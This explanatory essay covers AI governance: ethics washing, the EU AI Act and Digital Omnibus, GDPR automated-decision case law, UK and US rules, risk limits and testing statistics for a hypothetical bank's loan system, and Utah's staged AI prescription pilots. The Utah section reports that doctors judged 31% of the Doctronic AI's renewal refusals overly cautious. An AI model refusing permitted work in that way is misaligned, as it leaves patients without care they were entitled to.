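Publishing principles can make an organisation look honest. Freiman reports that Metzinger accused the EU project of serving this purpose and called the story of trustworthy AI "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for companies taking part in ethical debates to delay or prevent legislation. He also warned that technology firms were funding university research for the same reason, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Freiman lists related tactics, such as "ethics-shopping", in which a company picks the principles that justify what it already does.

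*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, describes how the expert group worked. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from industry lobby groups, while only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to draw up "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Metzinger said that industry members pressed to have the term "red lines" removed, and it does not appear in the final guidelines.

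This is good evidence that industry influenced the text, but there is less evidence that the guidelines delayed legislation for long. The group suspended its discussion of new laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. But in 2021 the Commission proposed a binding law that included a list of prohibited practices, and the EU enacted it in 2024. Metzinger himself considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, repeated the conceptual objection but called the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

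Customers can test a bank's published principles by asking whether it has ever given up a profitable use of AI because of them.

### Is "trustworthy" the same as "of acceptable risk"?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make a separate criticism of the AI Act, the EU's binding law. They argue that the EU chose to understand trustworthiness as the acceptability of a system's risks, and that its idea of trust is simplistic. They trace the approach to a 2020 White Paper, in which the Commission named lack of trust as a main obstacle to the spread of AI and promised an "ecosystem of trust". The 2021 proposal for the Act prohibited uses with unacceptable risks. It required high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before going on the market, to ensure that they were trustworthy.

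A risk can be acceptable to one person and not to another. Suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses 3% of sound applicants overall, but 15% of those who are self-employed. The developer may find the overall rate acceptable, but a self-employed applicant faces a much higher risk, and nobody has asked her whether she accepts it. *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) reports that Laux and colleagues objected that the proposed law left risk assessment to developers, and recommended involving other people in it.

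The Commission's hope that regulation would produce trust is also doubtful. In an earlier version of the article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's actual trust in AI could fail to match how trustworthy it is. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports similar criticism from healthcare, where trust depends on relationships as well as on reducing risk.

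Laux and colleagues are right that acceptable risk is too narrow a meaning for "trustworthy", but this does not make the Act's limits on risk a mistake. No system is free of risk, so any law that permits AI has to allow some, and inspectors can examine error rates more easily than motives. The Act can also be read more favourably. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets it as linking a person's act of trusting to the response of the party she trusts. The final Act does aim to promote trustworthy AI but, as *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) observes, it sets no explicit goal for human trust. A bank whose system passes can say that it met a legal standard, but it cannot conclude from this that applicants ought to trust the system.

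### When distrust is healthy

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) argues that some people should distrust a system even if it meets every requirement. In its hypothetical example, a health insurer uses a certified system to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. A customer has reason to be wary because the insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, even if it does not do so. Better software would not remove that reason, because her distrust concerns how the insurer uses the system.

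Paaßen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risk from danger. Risk is the possible harm from one's own decision, while danger comes from outside. The bank takes a risk when it adopts a loan system, but the system is a danger to the applicant because she had no part in that decision. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so on his view it makes no sense to expect the applicant to trust the system.

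Distrust has drawbacks too. Paaßen and colleagues cite research in which distrustful people did better in unusual situations, but note that distrust can lead people to reject correct information. They accept that distrust may delay useful systems, but think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI.

Their definition of distrust includes intuitive unease as well as reasoned doubt, which makes it harder to tell healthy distrust from prejudice. They suggest judging distrust by what the distrustful person does trust. A loan officer who has seen many sound self-employed applicants refused has better grounds for distrust than a colleague who simply dislikes computers.

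The philosopher Onora O'Neill aims for well-placed trust rather than more trust, and she applies the same standard to distrust. Ryan quotes her observation that people can trust deceivers and fail to trust those who are trustworthy.

### What an organisation has to prove, and to whom

An organisation that accepts O'Neill's aim has to give people the evidence they need to judge the organisation, which depends on their role. The developer has to prove to the bank, and the bank to its loan officers, that the system is reliable for each kind of applicant. These duties would change little if everyone stopped using the word "trustworthy".

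An applicant needs to know what the bank uses the system for, how it profits from that use, and who will correct a wrong refusal. These are facts about the bank rather than its software. An accuracy figure is of little use to her. A regulator needs all of these facts, the test results, and a record of who judged the remaining risks acceptable and which applicants bear them.

Good evidence also reduces how much people have to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain point, the more closely someone monitors another person, the less she trusts them. That loss of trust might spoil a friendship, but a borrower has little reason to mind it when dealing with a bank. If outside auditors check the bank's decisions, she can depend on the bank with less faith in its goodwill. But the bank can still retrain the system after the auditors leave, and until they return, she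 has to trust the bank to test the new version properly.

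## What does the law require?

The law turns trustworthy AI into separate duties that one party owes another. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on the developers and deployers of risky systems and gives some rights to the people those systems affect. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions that software can make alone. The United Kingdom has loosened that limit. In the United States, federal guidance on AI is mostly voluntary, but some states have passed binding rules.

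### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. The invented bank's loan system is in the second group.

A developer can sometimes show that a system in the second group is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The developer of the loan system cannot use this exemption, because it never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan.

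In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the full list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law doesn't change the wording of the articles on oversight, information for deployers, deployers' duties and explanations. It slightly changes the article on impact assessments and postpones most of the duties for high-risk systems.

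### What the developer owes the bank

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, the loan system might show officers how uncertain each recommendation is, and the developer might instruct the bank to have a second officer check the least certain cases.

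The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official page for the amended text, lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
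- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues called epistemic access and causal power. The article does not mention whether overseers have enough time or any incentive to intervene, but a developer has little control over either. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. An officer may know about the bias and still give in to it, so experiments are needed to test whether this kind of oversight catches errors.

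Under Article 13, the developer must give the bank clear instructions for use. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks, and the oversight measures. "When appropriate", they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The system's weak results for self-employed applicants plainly belong in the instructions, but the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate.

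The developer of a loan system also assesses whether the system meets the requirements and signs a declaration that it does. Like the expert group's checklist, this is a self-assessment, although a regulator can check it later. According to the official text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which outside assessment bodies have a role.

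### What the bank has to do

The bank's main duties are in Article 26. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not explicitly require that officers have enough time, but a bank that gave them three minutes per application would find it hard to argue that it was providing the necessary support.

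The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the bank to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The bank must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must tell the developer and the regulator and stop using the system.

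The Act treats a bank's general monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules mainly protect the soundness of banks. A system that turned away good self-employed customers might cost a bank little, so the bank's usual risk reports could miss the problem. Banks must still assign competent overseers.

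Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most private companies are exempt, but those that assess creditworthiness are not, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives banks as an example. The assessment has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often the bank will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer
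- how people will oversee it
- what the bank will do if those harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints

The bank must send the results to the regulator, but the article does not require it to publish them. An applicant may therefore never learn that the bank had identified a risk to people like her.

Before the Omnibus, the fundamental rights assessment had to complement the one that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Now the bank can refer to the GDPR assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever it already covers the same issues. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the change.

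In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the fundamental rights assessment but warns that the shortcut could narrow it to data protection. The bank could avoid this, since a good GDPR assessment also considers wider risks to people's rights. But if its GDPR assessment dealt mainly with data security, copying from it would leave out the high refusal rate among the self-employed.

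National authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment depends on national law.

### What applicants can expect

Two different rules require organisations to tell people about AI. Under Article 50, developers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty would cover a chatbot that answers questions about loans on the bank's website. The article also requires developers to mark AI-generated content and deployers to disclose deepfakes.

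The loan system does not interact with applicants, so Article 50 does not help them. Article 26, however, requires the bank to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, even if an officer is also involved.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

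A refused applicant could learn from the explanation that the bank had relied on an out-of-date salary. But Article 86 does not oblige the bank to correct the figure, hear her side or decide again. To get any of these, she needs to use data protection law or the bank's own complaints procedure. The right to an explanation also applies only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc published an argument that its practical effect may therefore be limited, since the GDPR contains a similar right.

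### Start dates and late standards

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, such as the bank's, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

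Standards matter because the Act is deliberately vague. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. A developer that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The EU first asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The new start dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if standards are still missing.

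Some duties already apply. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, although developers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. Organisations must also support the development of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which used to require measures to ensure, as far as possible, sufficient literacy.

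The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Between those dates, an applicant refused by a bank could argue that she already has the right, and the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

An existing loan system may escape the high-risk duties for much longer. If a system was on the market before the start date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the date the developer first supplied that type and model. A bank could therefore install a system in 2029 that was first sold in 2027, and owe none of these duties as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private banks have no final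 deadline.

A bank might keep an ageing model to avoid the Act's duties if retraining it on new loans counts as a significant change. If retraining does not count, a system's recommendations could change for years without the duties ever applying to it.

### When software decides alone

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers the bank's system whatever its age. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

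European data protection authorities have said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An officer decides every application at the invented bank, so the word "solely" seems to leave the bank outside the rule only if the officer meets these conditions.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman on how likely she was to repay, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had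 calculated the score and the agency would say it had decided nothing.

The judgment matters to the bank if it buys scores from an agency. If a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, the agency's scoring comes under Article 22, even if an officer signs every refusal. The court did not say how often a lender must follow scores to count as drawing strongly on them. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because officers might check each file properly and still agree with an accurate score, so the bank would need records of what they checked.

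A second case concerned what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that an organisation could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A loan applicant, for example, might learn that she would have passed if her income had been €200 a month higher.

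The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act cover different refusals. If the system effectively decides, the applicant can use the GDPR to demand an explanation and contest the result. If an officer makes a real decision based on the system's output, the applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86 but has no right to contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

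The table applies the EU rules to the bank.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | At the invented bank | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer owes the deployer a system that people can oversee | Officers can see how uncertain a recommendation is and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer owes the deployer instructions and performance data | The bank learns that the system is weak on self-employed applicants | 2 December 2027 |
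| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer must assign competent overseers and tell affected people about the system | The bank trains officers, gives them authority to override, and informs applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer owes the regulator an impact assessment | The bank describes the risk to the self-employed and how it will handle complaints | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The developer must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | The website's chatbot identifies itself as AI | 2 August 2026 |
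| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation | A refused applicant learns what part the system played and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but disputable until December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes a solely automated decision needs a legal exception and must provide safeguards | If officers only rubber-stamp refusals, applicants can demand a human review and contest the result | 25 May 2018 |

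### The United Kingdom

Until February 2026, UK law had the same rule on automated decisions as the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can generally make such decisions without fitting them into one of the EU's three exceptions, although stricter limits apply when the decisions use sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

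A British bank could therefore let its system refuse loans on its own, provided that applicants had these safeguards. For lending, the difference from the EU may be small in practice, because an EU bank can sometimes rely on the exception for contracts. But unlike a British bank, it has to show that automation is necessary.

The Act gives little detail on what makes human involvement meaningful. An organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes a report of 14 September 2026 in which Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

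An officer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen before she opens the file might fail this test, even if she then reads the file carefully. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would also require the practical power to act in time, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues called causal power.

The committee called for a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body established by law. It also wanted to require developers to submit powerful models for evaluation. These are recommendations, and the UK still has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

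### The United States

The US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Lending is a partial exception because older laws cover it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the applicant does not have to prove that AI played any part. But this law does not require the lender to mention AI or to have a human review the decision.

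Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems used in important decisions, including loan decisions. The state postponed the law until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on transparency and recourse. Deployers must tell people that they use these systems and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the system's role in it. People can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

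California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They have to notify people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. A business often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

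The California rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the EU's requirements for overseers. But in California, a business with a properly involved human falls outside the rules on automated decisions, whereas an EU deployer must provide such a person and still meet its other duties.

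The California rules may do little for loan applicants, because the state's privacy law excludes personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes much of what a bank collects for a personal loan. Other local rules cover particular uses. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring tools.

State rules also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so businesses in Colorado and California have to prepare for January unless a court blocks the rules or Congress overrides them.

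## How does an organisation turn the goal into daily work?

The invented bank needs specific people to do each job and record what they did if it is to meet its legal duties and the requirements on the three lists. The table follows its loan system from the first proposal until the bank switches it off. Job titles vary between organisations, but each step needs one named person, because a task assigned to a whole committee is easily left undone.

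| Step | What happens | Person responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The lending department says what the system is for, and the bank adds it to its list of AI systems | Head of lending | Inventory entry |
| Risk rating | The bank decides how much scrutiny the system needs | Risk manager | Rating, with reasons |
| Impact assessment | Staff work out who could be harmed, and how | Compliance officer | Impact assessment |
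| Requirements | The bank turns those harms into limits it can measure | Head of lending | Signed list of requirements |
| Testing | Analysts who did not choose the system check it against the limits | Head of model validation | Test report |
| Release | The bank approves, restricts, postpones or rejects the system | Chief risk officer | Signed decision, with remaining risks |
| Monitoring | Staff compare live results with the limits | Credit manager | Monthly report |
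| Incidents | Staff contain a failure, help those affected and find the cause | Operations manager | Incident log |
| Retirement | The bank switches the system off and moves the work elsewhere | Head of lending | Closing report |

### Three tools for organising the work

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts this work into four functions. "Govern" covers the policies, roles and culture that support the other three, including the inventory and the rules for retiring systems. "Map" establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might harm. "Measure" tests and tracks the risks identified in mapping, and "manage" decides what to do about them. NIST expects most organisations to start with mapping once they have set up governance, but it doesn't intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed order. If monitoring shows that far more self-employed people are applying for loans than before,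 the bank has to repeat the mapping.

The EU expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a list of questions about a single AI system, grouped under the seven requirements. They include whether the organisation has trained the people who oversee the system, and whether it has a procedure to keep users from relying on it too much. The group advised organisations to consider the system's effects on fundamental rights first, and then to have a team from several departments answer the questions. A mixed team is sensible because a bank's compliance officer may believe that loan officers can override the system, while the loan officers know that nobody dares to. ALTAI sets no pass mark, so the bank still has to decide how much training or accuracy is enough.

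ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation as a whole. It requires an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess and treat its risks, assess how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself, review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers. The organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

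Outside bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard does not set a limit on wrong refusals, so a bank could follow every clause and still choose a very lax limit. The bank might use the standard to set up its routines, NIST's functions to plan the work on each system, and ALTAI to look for gaps before release.

### From proposal to requirements

The head of lending first has to explain why the bank needs an AI system. The companion guidance in NIST's *Manage* advises organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits and to consider alternatives that don't use AI. For example, if applications take too long because the form is confusing, the bank could rewrite the form instead.

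The inventory entry gives the system's purpose, version, developer, owner and data sources. Keeping the inventory complete is hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which employees have approved AI tools at work but use personal accounts on other services for some queries. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot at home is using an AI system in the bank's lending that the inventory will not show.

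The risk rating combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The loan system gets a high rating because it affects people's access to credit, while a program that books meeting rooms gets a low one. A low rating means less work for the department that wants the system, so the risk manager, rather than the head of lending, assigns the rating.

The compliance officer then lists specific harms to specific people, such as refusing a loan to a self-employed plumber who would have repaid it, or giving a young borrower a loan she cannot afford. The bank's staff may not know what happens to people after a refusal, but a debt adviser could tell them that some turn to much more expensive lenders.

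"The system should be fair" is not something an analyst can test. The bank might write requirements like these:

- Safety: serious failures, as the bank defines them, occur in no more than 0.1% of applications.
- Fairness: among applicants whom two senior officers independently judge to be sound, the system recommends refusing no more than 5% in any employment group.
- Transparency: the officer can see which facts weighed most in each recommendation.
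- Human agency: an applicant who disputes a fact gets an answer, from a person who can change the decision, within five working days.

Some risks are hard to measure, such as the chance that refused applicants feel too intimidated to complain. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Otherwise, a reader of the test report may assume that a risk without a figure does not exist.

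### Setting a limit on harm

NIST expects organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate but leaves the level to them. The bank first has to define the failure it wants to count. Suppose it counts a recommendation as a serious failure if following it would give someone a loan she clearly cannot afford, or refuse her one because of an obvious error. The bank expects 40,000 applications a year.

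Current practice gives the organisation a starting point. If a review of old files suggests that officers working alone make such mistakes in 0.2% of cases, or 80 a year, a system that made more would be hard to justify. The directors might choose half that rate, the 0.1% in the list of requirements, or 40 serious failures a year. They could set a stricter limit for unaffordable loans than for mistaken refusals, because an officer can reverse a refusal within days but a family may take years to recover from insolvency. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reasons similarly about medical AI. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

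The bank also needs a limit for each group. If 4,000 of the applicants were self-employed and all 40 failures fell on them, the bank would meet its overall limit, but the failure rate for self-employed applicants would be 1%, ten times that limit. The directors should set the limits before they see any test results, or they will be tempted to pick ones that the system already meets. They should also ask for outside comment, perhaps from a consumer organisation.

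### Why testing alone rarely proves that a system is safe enough

Suppose the analysts run the system on 300 past applications, and experts who check every recommendation find no serious failure. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 99% chance of getting through each case safely, so its chance of getting through all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, the bank would have 400 serious failures in 40,000 applications, ten times its limit.

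Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the "rule of three". After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*.

| Tests with no serious failure | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in 40,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
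| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the bank needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support its limit of 0.1%. If one test failed, it would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure. The upper limit is higher for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 test cases came from self-employed people, the failure rate for them could be almost 10%.

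The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones, and that the experts notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 2%. Lenders have a further difficulty. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so its records contain little evidence of wrongful refusals. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants the system would refuse, provided they could afford the payments, and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans.

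Analysts can also write difficult cases, such as an applicant with two part-time jobs and a recent change of name. These are good for finding faults, but they do not show how often the faults will occur in ordinary use.

Because testing leaves so much uncertainty, the bank should also limit the damage a failure can do. It could cap the size of loans on which the system advises, exclude self-employed applicants for now, and have the software withhold a recommendation when the income data are more than three months old. The chief risk officer then considers both the test results and these restrictions when deciding whether to approve the system. NIST recommends that independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, take part in regular assessments, and that executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The signed decision should list the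 remaining risks and the events that would cancel the approval.

### Staged release in Utah

An organisation can collect many more cases by releasing a system in stages, with people checking everything at first and less as the evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicines. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies testing AI products under supervision, and since January 2026 it has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The system cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or supply controlled drugs.

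In the pilot described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician, and doctors check random samples.

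The state tightened the first stage while the pilot was running. Under the original contract, the company could move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Doctors might then have stopped checking prescriptions for a rarely requested group of drugs in advance because the system had done well on common ones. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the state must still approve the move.

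Two other pilots set explicit pass marks. The first, run by the company Legion, covers renewals of psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). After that, doctors check monthly random samples. By the rule of three, if the first 250 cases had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 also had none, that limit would fall to 0.3%.

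The second, run by Nolla Health, began in autumn 2026 and lets AI issue first prescriptions for mild acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued during a stage of 500 patients, and then reviews a weekly sample. The state instead describes two doctors approving each prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10%. Under the state's rules, a system can advance to the next stage only if it agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require the system to block the request or hand it to a human.

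The rule about hard stops is strict, but its value depends on how many hard stops the test includes. If only 20 of 300 patients have one and the system catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The same applies to the bank, where a test of 300 applications may include very few with the rare problem that matters most.

Doctronic's early results also depend heavily on how the company counts agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, using reviews by the company's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. If the state applied the acne pilot's 95%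 pass mark, the system would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. A second opinion is reasonable because doctors disagree among themselves, but seeking one only when the first doctor hesitates can raise the agreement rate but cannot lower it.

In the other 28% of cases the AI declined to renew, and the doctors considered 31% of these decisions overly cautious. One of the company's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Patients might benefit, but the earlier results would be from a different version of the system. A bank that adjusted its loan system in this way would need to repeat at least the tests that the change affected.

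The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), shows the kind of records that staged release requires. Each month the company must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, what users complained about, and a random sample of successes and failures. It must also report any harm from a renewal, but only if it becomes aware of the harm. A patient who feels ill after a renewal may see her usual doctor and never tell the company, so the reports may miss some cases.

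About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Data obtained by journalists and cited by Nonalgorithmic suggest the benefits may be modest so far. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600.

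Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state in April to suspend it immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because doctors were still reviewing every refill. That addressed the board's concern about the first stage only. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to the later stages, in which human review becomes occasional. Staged release does reduce review in this way, and whether that is a fault depends on the evidence collected before each step and on how quickly full review resumes after a problem. For the acne pilot, the state says that a severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours and returns the system to full review by doctors. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

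Naming a responsible person does little to protect anyone unless that person has real duties. This would be true of the names in the bank's table, as it is of the doctors named under the contract. A licensed doctor's name is on every renewal, but the state agreed not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue.

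The bank could begin with a stage safer than any of Utah's, in which the system produces recommendations for several months without showing them to anyone and officers decide as before. Analysts could compare the recommendations to the officers' decisions without risk to applicants. In the next stage, officers would see the recommendations and a second officer would review every case. The bank would move to reviewing samples only after several thousand cases.

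### Capability thresholds at AI developers

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models cannot set a limit on harm as the bank does, because their models have no fixed list of uses. Some of the possible harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are also so severe that no yearly number would be tolerable. Leading developers therefore base release decisions on what a model can do. They define a dangerous capability in advance, test for it, and require stronger safeguards if the model has it.

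Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all work broadly like this. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm reaches "Critical" and also needs safeguards during development.

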